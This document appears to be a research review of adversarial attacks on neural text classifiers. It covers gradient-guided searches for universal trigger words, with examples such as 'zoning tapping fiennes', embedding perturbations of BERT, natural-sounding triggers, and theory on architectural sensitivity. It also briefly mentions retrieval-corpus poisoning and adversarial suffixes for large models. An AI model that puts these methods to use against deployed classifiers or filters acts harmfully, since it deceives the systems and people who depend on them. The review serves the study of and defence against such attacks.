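# Architecture and pre-trained embeddings as sources of adversarial vulnerability in text classifiers, and the transfer of attacks between models

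## Text classifiers, word embeddings and adversarial texts

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or news stories by topic. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled examples. They do well on ordinary text, but inserting or replacing a few words can produce an adversarial text, which the classifier mislabels even though a human reader would still label it correctly.

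Researchers have proposed three sources of adversarial vulnerability in text classifiers: the design of the network, the pre-trained word vectors that many networks start from, and accidental patterns in the training examples. It is also unclear why an attack made on one classifier sometimes fools another that the attacker has never seen. Each proposed source relates to a different stage in how a classifier turns words into a label, so this section begins with those stages.

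### From words to a label

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* by Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) includes a film review that can be shortened to "visually imaginative and thoroughly delightful". A sentiment classifier first splits this text into tokens, the units it works with, which here are the five words. It then looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row for every word in the classifier's vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, so the review becomes a grid of five rows and 300 columns.

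The encoder then turns the sequence of word vectors into one summary vector, which has the same length whether the review has five words or fifty. Finally, an output layer computes a score for each label from the summary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative". The classifier returns the label with the higher probability.

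Training sets the numbers in the network. For each labelled example, the training program measures the gap between the network's probabilities and the right answer (the loss), computes how a small change in each number would alter the loss (the gradient), and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker with a copy of the network can apply the same calculation to the input words to search for words that would cause a wrong classification.

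### Three encoders

The convolutional network, or CNN, looks at small groups of neighbouring words. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described a simple version that later work took as a benchmark. Its basic part is a filter, a set of weights w that covers h words at a time. At position i the filter computes

cᵢ = f(w · xᵢ + b)

where xᵢ is the vectors of the h words starting at position i, joined end to end, b is a constant and f is a simple non-linear function. A filter two words wide slides over the example review and produces four values, for "visually imaginative", "imaginative and", "and thoroughly" and "thoroughly delightful". If training has tuned it to strong praise, the last value will probably be the highest. The network keeps that maximum and throws the other three away, a step known as max-pooling.

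Kim used 100 filters at each of three widths (three, four and five words), so the summary vector has 300 numbers, one maximum per filter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, built a much smaller CNN with six filters at each of four widths, which gives 24 numbers. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains that max-pooling discards information about how often features occur and in what order. The maximum is the same whether a feature occurs once or ten times, and word order affects it only within a filter's window.

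A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network: it processes the words in order and carries a state from each word to the next. The state has two parts, a memory c and an output h. At every word the network computes three "gates", vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word and the previous output. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, the input gate multiplies the new content g that the current word offers, and the output gate controls how much of the memory shows in h:

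c(new) = forget × c(old) + input × g

h(new) = output × tanh(c(new))

A forget gate near 1 keeps the information from earlier words, and one near 0 erases it. This design is meant to capture dependencies between distant words, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019). The last h, computed after "delightful", serves as the summary of the whole review. The LSTM that Li and colleagues tested has two such layers with 512 numbers in the state. Wallace and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, which adds a second pass from right to left.

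Self-attention drops the left-to-right procedure. It rebuilds each word's vector as a weighted mix of all the words in the text, computed in one go. The network multiplies each word vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To rebuild "delightful" it takes the dot product of that word's query with the key of each of the five words, which gives five scores. It divides the scores by a constant, puts them through softmax so that they become weights adding up to 1, and adds up the five values in those proportions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the calculation for all words at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

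Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key. Networks usually run several of these calculations, called "heads", side by side, each with its own matrices, and join the results. The output is still one vector per word, so a classifier must combine these vectors into a single summary. Li and colleagues used one self-attention layer with five heads, followed by a pooling layer that averages the word vectors with learned weights. A weighted sum by itself does not depend on word order, so larger models of this family add a vector for each word's position to the input.

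### Where word vectors come from

The embedding table can start out as random numbers, which are then adjusted along with the network's other weights during training on the labelled examples. But a network learns little about rare words from a few thousand film reviews, so many developers have started from pre-trained embeddings, which are tables that someone else has learned from billions of words of unlabelled text and made available for download. All of these tables rely on the idea that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The most common ones are static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence.

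Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the two methods behind word2vec. The "continuous bag-of-words" method averages the vectors of the neighbouring words to predict the word in the middle, while "skip-gram" predicts the neighbours from the middle word. Scoring every word in the vocabulary at each step takes a lot of computation, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, proposed negative sampling, which reduces prediction to a series of yes-or-no questions. If "thoroughly" occurs next to "delightful", training adjusts their vectors to raise their dot product. It then draws a few words at random, such as "carburettor", and adjusts the vectors to lower their dot product with "thoroughly". Over billions of these adjustments, words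 that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

GloVe works from counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tabulate how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus. Their argument for doing so is that meaning shows up in ratios. In a corpus of six billion tokens "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it is close to 1. The method then looks for vectors that reproduce the logarithms of the counts, by minimising

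Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words, where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w and w̃ are the vectors of the two words and the b terms are constants for each word. The weight f gives rare pairs little influence and stops growing once a pair has occurred 100 times.

fastText extends skip-gram to parts of words. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, give a vector to every run of three to six letters and represent a word as the sum of its runs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through "where": with marks for the beginning and end of the word, its three-letter runs are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>", and the whole word counts as one more piece. A word that never occurred in the training text still gets a vector this way, which GloVe and word2vec cannot offer. The original GloVe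 table has no entry for "covid", for example. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained replacements on recent text, and they still see a use for static vectors where data or computing power is scarce.

Words used in similar contexts can differ in sentiment. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in the word2vec table is "good", presumably because the two fit into the same sentences. A developer can address this by fine-tuning the embedding, which means letting training on the labelled examples change the table too. After Kim did this on film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "terrible". The alternative is to freeze the embedding, so that training adjusts only the encoder and the output layer. Both options beat a random start in Kim's tests. Accuracy on one set of film reviews was 82.7% with random vectors, 86.8% with frozen word2vec vectors and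 87.2% with fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning pre-trained embeddings adds information about the labelled examples to the embedding table, so researchers can no longer cleanly tell whether a weakness came from the original embeddings or from the training data. Li and colleagues froze all their pre-trained embeddings for this reason.

Contextual embeddings compute a word's vector from the sentence around it, so "sharp" has different vectors in "a sharp script" and "a sharp drop in quality". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) presented ELMo, which runs LSTMs over the text in both directions, in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained one direction to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word, on about 30 million sentences. A word's ELMo vector is a weighted sum of the layers' outputs at that word. A classifier typically keeps ELMo's weights frozen and concatenates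 this vector with a static one.

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a stack of self-attention layers. The smaller version has twelve layers and 110 million weights. During pre-training, the developers hid 15% of the tokens and had the network predict them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. To classify a text, BERT adds a special marker at the front and uses the final vector at that position as a summary of the text. Devlin and colleagues then fine-tune all the weights on labelled examples.

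BERT can also serve as a frozen embedding beneath another encoder. Li and colleagues used it this way, feeding its last layer into their LSTM, CNN and self-attention classifiers. This makes the experiments systematic but, as they acknowledge, it makes the architectures harder to compare, because a "BERT plus LSTM" classifier has many self-attention layers beneath the LSTM. Frozen BERT also differs from the fine-tuned BERT that Devlin and colleagues recommend, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

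### Words, sub-words and characters

Models can split text into words, sub-words or characters. A word-level classifier usually takes its vocabulary from the training data and treats any other word as "unknown". BERT uses a vocabulary of 30,000 sub-words, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. *DPRK-BERT* (2021) explains that the tokenizer, WordPiece, builds this vocabulary from the frequencies of characters and character sequences in a large body of text. ELMo works from single characters, so it has no unknown words.

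An attacker has to work in the same units as the model, which causes a problem when those units are sub-words. Suppose a search finds that the fragment "oot", as the continuation of a word, is harmful to BERT. Once the attacker types it into a review, the tokenizer may split the text differently, so that the network never receives the fragment. Li and colleagues avoided this by allowing only whole words, which make up 76.6% of BERT's vocabulary. A word-level model is also less likely to treat whole words as unknown when someone tries the same attack on it.

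### Kinds of attack

Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input x′ that the model f mislabels, made by slightly changing an input x that f labels correctly. The definition comes from work on images, where the change can be too small to see. It is harder to apply to text because words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, readers notice most edits, and some edits change the correct label. Deleting "not" from a review, for example, may reverse its meaning, in which case the classifier should reverse its label. Attackers therefore need rules about which changes are valid. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their attacks on film reviews, since fooling a classifier by adding "amazing" to the start of a negative review is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

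Attacks differ in how much work they need per text. A per-example attack searches for separate edits to each input, often replacing words with near-synonyms. A universal adversarial text is a short sequence of words that causes the classifier to make errors on almost any input it is added to. Wallace and colleagues call this a trigger, and found "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive film reviews. Placed in front of one such review, it gives "zoning tapping fiennes visually imaginative and thoroughly delightful". The result doesn't read as natural English, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) objects that simple checks can catch such sequences. However, the search has to succeed only once, after which anyone can add the words to any text without access to the model or technical skill.

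A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, called the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are equivalent because each text has only one wrong label.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the network itself, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. With black-box access, an attacker can at most submit texts and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can still train a similar model, attack it with white-box methods, and try the resulting texts on the real target. If they fool the target too, the attack has transferred. The model used to create the attack is called the source model, and the target is called the victim model. The transfer rate is the share of attacks fooling the source model that also fool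 the victim model.

Attacks are usually scored by their success rate, but varying definitions of it cause confusion. Li and colleagues take test texts that do not belong to the target class, insert the attack words and count the share that the model assigns to the target class. This definition also counts ordinary mistakes, so if a model already labels 12 in 100 positive reviews negative, the success rate is 12% before any attack. For classification, Wallace and colleagues mainly report accuracy under attack. The two figures add up to 100% on a two-label task, but they may not with three or more labels, because the model can choose a wrong label other than the target. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe a looser measure from image research, the fooling ratio, which counts every changed prediction, even from wrong to right.

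### The datasets

Most of the experiments use a handful of public datasets.

- **MR** has 10,662 film reviews of one sentence each, labelled positive or negative.
- **SST-2**, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 9,613 film-review sentences, also positive or negative, with the neutral ones left out.
- **Yelp** (the "polarity" version) has longer customer reviews with the same two labels, 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing.
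- **AG News** has 120,000 news items for training and 7,600 for testing, under four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.
- **SNLI**, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has about 550,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

The figures for MR and SST-2 are Kim's, and those for Yelp and AG News come from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2016). SST-2 is derived from MR, so a finding that holds on both has been tested less broadly than one that holds on film reviews and news.

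### Three places to look for the weakness

If the architecture makes a classifier vulnerable, it does so through the way the encoder combines words. A CNN filter that responds strongly to an inserted phrase will pass on only that maximum, whereas an encoder that averages over all the words in the review might dilute the phrase. Changing only the encoder should then change the attack's success rate.

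Pre-trained embeddings are also suspect, because thousands of classifiers use the same few downloaded embedding tables. If a table makes certain words harmful, classifiers built on it should share weaknesses whatever their encoder, and attacks should transfer easily between them.

Training data can make a classifier vulnerable through dataset artifacts, which are words that correlate with a label without being a sound reason for it. Suppose "sequel" happened to occur mostly in negative reviews. A classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker could exploit this by inserting "sequel" into positive ones. If artifacts cause the vulnerability, the words that attacks find should occur with the target class more often than expected by chance, and they should work on different architectures trained on the same examples.

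The three explanations can all be partly right. An artifact does harm only if the encoder lets it dominate, and a pre-trained embedding table may make it easier or harder to learn. No single experiment separates the explanations, so the sections below take several kinds of evidence in turn: demonstrations of attacks, mathematical theory, experiments that change one component at a time, word statistics from the training data, measurements of transfer, and tests on commercial services.

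## How universal adversarial texts are found, and what the first attacks showed

A universal adversarial text has to work on inputs that the attacker has not seen, so the search for one is an averaging problem. Let f be the classifier, l′ the target class, and w ⊕ x the text x with the words w inserted. The attacker looks for

w* = argmin_w E_x [ loss(l′, f(w ⊕ x)) ]

which is the word sequence with the lowest expected loss for the target class over all texts x of the kind the classifier handles. Training reduces the same loss, but here it measures the gap to a wrong label, and the words vary while the network's weights stay fixed. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the loss for the correct label instead. Nobody can average over all possible texts, so in practice attackers average over a sample and then test the result on other texts.

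Trying every sequence would take too long, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word sequences. Words are also discrete, so attackers can't adjust them gradually. In 2019, two groups published solutions that use gradients with respect to the word vectors.

### Two searches

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, start from random words and insert them into a sample text. For each inserted word, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's vector, then move the vector one step against the gradient for a targeted attack or along it for an untargeted one. The new point rarely coincides with a real word's vector, so they project it onto the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, which compares direction and ignores length. The search then moves on to the next sample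 text.

Wallace and colleagues instead estimate directly how the loss would change if another word took the current word's place. If e is the current word's vector, e′ a candidate's vector and g the gradient averaged over a batch of texts, a straight-line approximation gives

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

The term e · g is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the dot product e′ · g, and the candidate with the lowest value is the most promising. The idea comes from HotFlip, a 2018 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues for attacking classifiers that read text one character at a time. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), HotFlip needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to estimate the best change. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses the same formula to poison documents that language models retrieve, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation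 through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to rewrite a model's output so that a model trained to copy it learns less.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose word vectors have only two dimensions, the current vector is (0.2, 0.1), the gradient is (0.5, −1.0) and the step size is 1. A targeted step moves the vector to (0.2, 0.1) − (0.5, −1.0) = (−0.3, 1.1). The vocabulary offers two candidates:

| Candidate | Length | Cosine similarity to (−0.3, 1.1) | Dot product with the gradient |
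|---|---|---|---|
| b = (−0.3, 1.0) | 1.04 | 0.9997 | −1.15 |
| c = (−0.4, 2.0) | 2.04 | 0.9976 | −2.20 |

Projection selects b, which points almost exactly towards the new position. The linear score selects c because a dot product grows with length and c is about twice as long as b, even though c's direction is slightly worse for reducing the loss.

Choosing c may not produce the larger gain that the score predicts, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current vector and c is about twice as far away as b. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the score only to make a shortlist. In the sentiment attack, they start from "the the the" and take the 20 best-scoring words for one position. They run the network with each word and keep the one with the lowest actual loss before moving to the next position. Checking several candidates this way greatly improved their results.

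Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured how accurately the gradient score ranks possible replacements. It ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, and in the top ten 58% of the time. They attacked a document retriever, so the figures for classifiers may differ.

The linear score nonetheless seems to be the better search method. Wallace and colleagues also tried projection, using straight-line distance in place of cosine similarity, and found it converged more slowly. The student project *Universal Adversarial Triggers* compared the two on one film-review classifier, with three inserted words. Projection cut accuracy to 68% on positive reviews and 39% on negative ones, while the linear score with a shortlist cut it to about 9% on both. Even sampling words at random and keeping those with the best loss beat projection,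 cutting accuracy to 11% and 20%. On SNLI the searches did about equally well. A classifier may therefore withstand a projection attack because the search is weak.

### What the embedding table contributes

In both searches, the rows of the embedding table are the only candidates and also determine the candidates' scores. If E is the table, with one row per word, the product E g gives the linear scores of the whole vocabulary at once. Wallace and colleagues found that this takes less computation than running the network once.

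An attacker therefore has the same candidate words for two classifiers that share a frozen embedding table, and only the gradient differs. This is one reason to expect attacks to transfer between them. Comparing tables is harder, because replacing the table changes both the search and the classifier. For example, if a table has a few very long vectors, the words they represent will tend to appear on many shortlists. If attacks succeed more often with one table than with another, the classifier may be weaker or the search may be easier.

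Both searches also need the network's weights and sample texts from the task, although Li and colleagues later found a way to do without the task's data.

### One to five words in front of the news

Behjati and colleagues attacked three recurrent classifiers on AG News, all with 512 numbers in the state and the same source of pre-trained word vectors. Besides a plain LSTM, they tested an averaged one, which takes the mean of its outputs at all the words, and a bidirectional one, which joins the last outputs of its two passes. The attack was untargeted, with the words inserted at the beginning. It left these accuracies, in per cent:

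| Inserted words | Plain LSTM | Averaged LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

An accuracy of 25% means the attack succeeded almost completely, because the test set has equally many items on each of its four topics and a classifier that labels everything Sci/Tech still gets a quarter of them right. Sci/Tech was the most common wrong answer in all the attacks on the plain LSTM. The single word "abandonware" cut that model's accuracy to 49.7%. Five randomly chosen words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so adding arbitrary words to the start of a text does not explain the larger drops.

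The choice of encoder appears to matter a lot when the attack is one word long, but the difference almost disappears with three words. The one-word difference also depends on where the word goes. At the end of the text, one word leaves the plain LSTM at 88.7% and the bidirectional one at 81.9%, while three words leave them at 45.9% and 34.4%. The plain LSTM is therefore more robust than the bidirectional one when the attack comes last but less robust when it comes first, so testing only one position could mislead a comparison of the architectures.

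Behjati and colleagues suggest that the plain LSTM gives more importance to the beginning of a text. This is surprising, because the network has the most steps in which to lose information about the first word. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that news items tend to name their subject early, so training produces weights that preserve the opening words. Position matters less in the bidirectional LSTM, possibly because the word at either end is the last one that one of the two passes processes.

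Behjati and colleagues' targeted attacks on the plain LSTM suggest that the training data also affects vulnerability. Two words aimed at Sci/Tech reduced accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 47.9% for World, 63.1% for Business and 71.9% for Sports. They think Sci/Tech is an easy target because it has many technical words that the other topics rarely use. They also attacked a film-review classifier with five labels, but its reported accuracy before the attack, 91.6%, is implausibly high for that task, so those results are best set aside.

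### Three words in front of a film review

Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2. They used one set of reviews to find the adversarial words and another to measure the drop in accuracy. "Zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer texts again lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

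These percentages are not directly comparable with those for AG News, because Wallace and colleagues score only the reviews that the attack is meant to flip, so complete success would be 0% rather than 25%. Even so, one word did far more damage to this bidirectional LSTM than to the one that Behjati and colleagues attacked. The encoders are of the same type, so something else must explain the difference. The film reviews are shorter, so there is less text to offset an inserted word, and the search was probably stronger.

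Wallace and colleagues also describe the word vectors as word2vec in the main text but as GloVe in the appendix, so their results can't be confidently attributed to either one.

They also attacked a version of the classifier that used ELMo. ELMo has no fixed table of word vectors to choose from, but its characters do have fixed vectors, so the search built a four-character "word" from letters and punctuation. Putting "u^{b" in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%, and putting "m&s~" in front of negative reviews lowered it from 90.1% to 52.2%. One real word had lowered the word-level classifier's accuracy to a similar level, 46%. A universal attack can therefore succeed without a table of static word vectors. Pre-training may still contribute to the vulnerability, because ELMo is pre-trained and strings like these are far outside the text it normally processes. The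 same search also found successful attacks on models for natural language inference and question answering.

### One vector added to every token

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, changed the text's embeddings instead of its words. They looked for one small vector δ, with length at most ε, that increases the average loss when added to every token's embedding. Because embeddings are continuous, ordinary gradient steps are enough, and δ doesn't have to be projected to a real word. After each step, the algorithm only has to shorten δ if its length exceeds ε.

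The classifier was the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned separately for four tasks. At the largest limit, ε = 0.2, the results were:

| Task | No change | Random vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is the review positive? | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.585 |
| QNLI: does the sentence answer the question? | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.499 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.748 |
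| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 0.585 | 0.578 | 0.168 |

The scores for SST-2 and QNLI are accuracies. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so BERT is vulnerable in particular directions rather than in general. Performance can also drop abruptly as the limit increases. On QNLI, accuracy was still 0.844 at a limit of 0.15.

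Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. This should work at least as well as one shared vector, because all the vectors could be made equal, yet it was less effective on every task (0.608 on SST-2 and 0.908 on QNLI). Rare words probably get too little training, so the weaker result again reflects the search more than the classifier.

The vectors barely changed which words are close to each other. On SST-2, an average of 83.5% of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same. But δ is not text, so an attacker would have to turn it back into words. Gao and Oates tried this by replacing one token in each text with the nearest neighbour of its shifted vector. They give a few examples from CoLA but no success rate. In one, "the bears sniffed" becomes "a bears sniffed", and the classifier changes its answer to "ungrammatical", which is correct for the new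 text.

Their experiment extends the evidence from LSTMs to a fine-tuned self-attention network. The two sets of results can't be compared directly, though, because shifting every token is very different from adding three words at the front.

### Attacks that sound more natural

The attack "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to detect because its words are rare. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report that the three words occur 14 times on average in the film-review training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews. To find attack words that resemble normal English, they searched the inputs of a text generator instead of the embedding table.

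The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. Song and colleagues insert the phrase into reviews, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the numbers, and adjust the numbers to increase the loss. They keep the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting point because the generator produces poor English from unusual inputs. They run 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, then choose the phrase that best combines low classifier accuracy with high probability under the language model GPT-2.

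They tested the phrases on a two-layer LSTM trained on SST-2, and compared them with the results of Wallace and colleagues' search on the same network. They also tried a control without any gradient, which was simply the most harmful of 256 random word sequences. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reviews and length of attack | No attack | Natural phrase | Wallace and colleagues' search | Best of 256 random sequences |
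|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 3 words | 89.0 | 43.0 | 18.9 | 49.2 |
| Positive, 8 words | 89.0 | 27.0 | 15.5 | 41.6 |
| Negative, 3 words | 82.6 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 32.8 |
| Negative, 8 words | 82.6 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 20.1 |

The three-word phrases were "but neither the" for positive reviews and "combined energy efficiency" for negative ones. The attack is weaker with natural wording but still works. When crowdworkers judged each text separately, they rated 44% of the texts with natural phrases as natural, compared with 23% of those with words from the older search and 83% of unaltered texts.

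Behjati and colleagues found that random words are nearly harmless, but they did not select the worst of many tries. In the random control, choosing the worst of 256 three-word sequences, without using a gradient, lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 32.8%. Harmful sequences must therefore be fairly common, at least for this classifier, and an attacker who can see only its outputs could find some by trial and error.

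*Universal Adversarial Triggers* used a simpler method to produce readable attacks. It keeps the linear score, discards candidates that don't fit common part-of-speech patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalizes sequences to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. The paper reports accuracies as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. But the method did not exclude sentiment words, and one of the phrases for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with this phrase is no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that labels it negative is not necessarily wrong.

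Excluding sentiment words with a list, as both Wallace et al. and Song et al. did, only partly solves this problem. In Song et al.'s tests, the older search still produced "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews, and "riveting" is praise. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports short suffixes that flip a commercial decision model's decisions on 43% of unseen documents. Its totals leave out sentiment because added text can change a review's sentiment. Topic labels are safer because a football report with "abandonware" in front of it is still about football.

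Universal attacks also work on larger language models used as classifiers. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) found suffixes of four to ten tokens that lower the accuracy of such models.

### One result, three explanations

None of these attacks identifies the component at fault, and the linear score itself shows why. By the chain rule of calculus, the score is a product of three factors:

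change in loss ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ Jᵀ h

The first factor is the difference between two rows of the embedding table. J comes from the encoder and measures how much each number in the summary vector changes when the inserted word's vector changes. The last factor, h, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the summary, and it depends on the output layer. Training on the labelled examples changes both J and h, as well as the embedding table if the developer fine-tuned it. A successful attack is a sign that the product is large, but any of the factors could be what makes it large.

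"Abandonware" fits all three explanations. If the word occurs in the training set only in Sci/Tech items, it is a dataset artifact. If it never occurs in the training set, its pre-trained vector may still be close to that of "software", in which case the association comes from the embeddings. In either case, adding the word at the front could lower the accuracy so much only because the LSTM preserved its effect to the end of the text. Behjati and colleagues do not report how often their attack words occur in the training data, so we can't tell from their results which of the first two explanations is correct.

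Separating the factors would require changing one while holding the others fixed. Behjati and colleagues varied the encoder only among recurrent networks and always used pre-trained vectors. Wallace and colleagues compared static with contextual embeddings, but attacked one with words and the other with characters. Nobody in these studies attacked a CNN classifier or one with randomly initialized embeddings.

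*Universal Adversarial Triggers* concludes that its classifier's original weakness was "a dataset problem rather than a model problem". The researchers repeatedly attacked the classifier and retrained it on reviews with the attack words in front, until accuracy under attack rose to just under 50%. But retraining changes the encoder's weights as well as the data, and they tried only one architecture. Another encoder might have resisted the attack without the extra examples.

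## Theory: how far one word's influence spreads in each architecture

The encoder's part in the linear score is J, the sensitivity of the summary vector to an inserted word. In simple cases, we can calculate J by hand from the three encoders' formulas.

### Maximum, chain and average

Suppose a CNN filter produces the values 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 on a short review, and max-pooling keeps 0.8. If an attacker inserts a word group that produces 2.5, the pooled value becomes 2.5, and nothing in the rest of the text can lower it, however long the text is. Padding aside, words added at the front leave the original groups intact, so they can raise a pooled value but never lower it. Most words have no influence, because their groups don't produce the highest value. In the original review, the 0.3 could change to anything below 0.8 without changing the pooled value, so for small changes J is zero for every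 word outside the group that produced 0.8.

Taking over one feature may not change the label, because the output layer combines many features. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) study the "safe radius", which is how far a word's vector can move before the label could change. They can't compute it exactly, so they prove a lower limit. For a CNN on some reviews from IMDB, a set of long film reviews, this limit exceeded the width of the whole embedding space, so no replacement of a single word could change those labels.

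In a recurrent network, a changed word alters every later state. The gates determine how much of the change reaches the final state. In an LSTM, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 1.5% of a word's direct contribution after 40 words, while a gate of 0.99 leaves 67%. The changed output also feeds into the later gates, which can strengthen or weaken the effect. Since training sets the gates, two LSTMs with the same architecture can differ greatly in how long a word's influence lasts.

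La Malfa and colleagues found that the safe radius was smallest for the first words of a text in their LSTMs, but not in CNNs. This fits Behjati and colleagues' finding that their plain LSTM was most vulnerable at the start of the text. But the bounds for the first words pass through the most steps, so the smaller radius may only reflect bounds that loosened along the way.

Averaging over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n. In the toy example, the average of the three values is 0.53. Adding the group with 2.5 raises it to 1.03, but if there were already 40 groups with the same average, it would rise only to 0.58. Three words inserted into a 17-word text, the average length in SST, make up 15% of the result, but only about 1% for an IMDB review of average length (231 words). Consistent with this, La Malfa and colleagues found that models trained on longer texts were more robust.

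This dilution works fully only if the other positions stay the same. In an averaged LSTM, a word at the front also changes every later state, which may be why Behjati and colleagues' averaged LSTM withstood one inserted word but not three.

### A theorem about self-attention

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, found that BERT was harder to fool than an LSTM when they replaced single words, and they offered a theorem to explain why. It concerns one self-attention layer with one head. Leaving out the constant divisor, the attention score between words i and j is

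sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Suppose the vector of word j changes by Δx, whose length is at most δ. For any other word i, only one score changes, the one for its attention to word j. In the five-word review "visually imaginative and thoroughly delightful", changing "delightful" alters one score for each of the other four words and all five of its own, so 9 of the 25 scores change.

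The change in one of the other words' scores is

s′ᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · v, with v = W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx

The length of v is at most Cδ, where C = ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. If xᵢ has length 1 and points in the same direction as v, the score can change by as much as Cδ. But in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The theorem assumes that the word vectors are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and concludes that

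E |s′ᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ| ≤ Cδ / √d

The factor 1/√d is 0.058 for d = 300, a common size for static embeddings, and 0.036 for d = 768, the size of the smaller BERT. The expected change is therefore at most about 6% of the largest possible change in the first case and 4% in the second.

The printed proof contains an error. It bounds the mean of xᵢ · v, but this mean is zero because xᵢ and −xᵢ are equally likely. Large positive and negative changes could cancel out in the mean, so the proof needs the mean absolute value. The theorem is still correct. The squares of the d coordinates of xᵢ add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/d, and the products of different coordinates average to zero. This gives E[(xᵢ · v)²] = ‖v‖²/d, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality completes the proof in one line:

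E |xᵢ · v| ≤ √E[(xᵢ · v)²] = ‖v‖ / √d ≤ Cδ / √d

The repair also gives a better estimate of how rare large changes are. With Cδ = 1 and d = 300, Hsieh and colleagues' version allows up to 29% of the scores to change by 0.2 or more. The bound on the squares lowers that limit to 8%.

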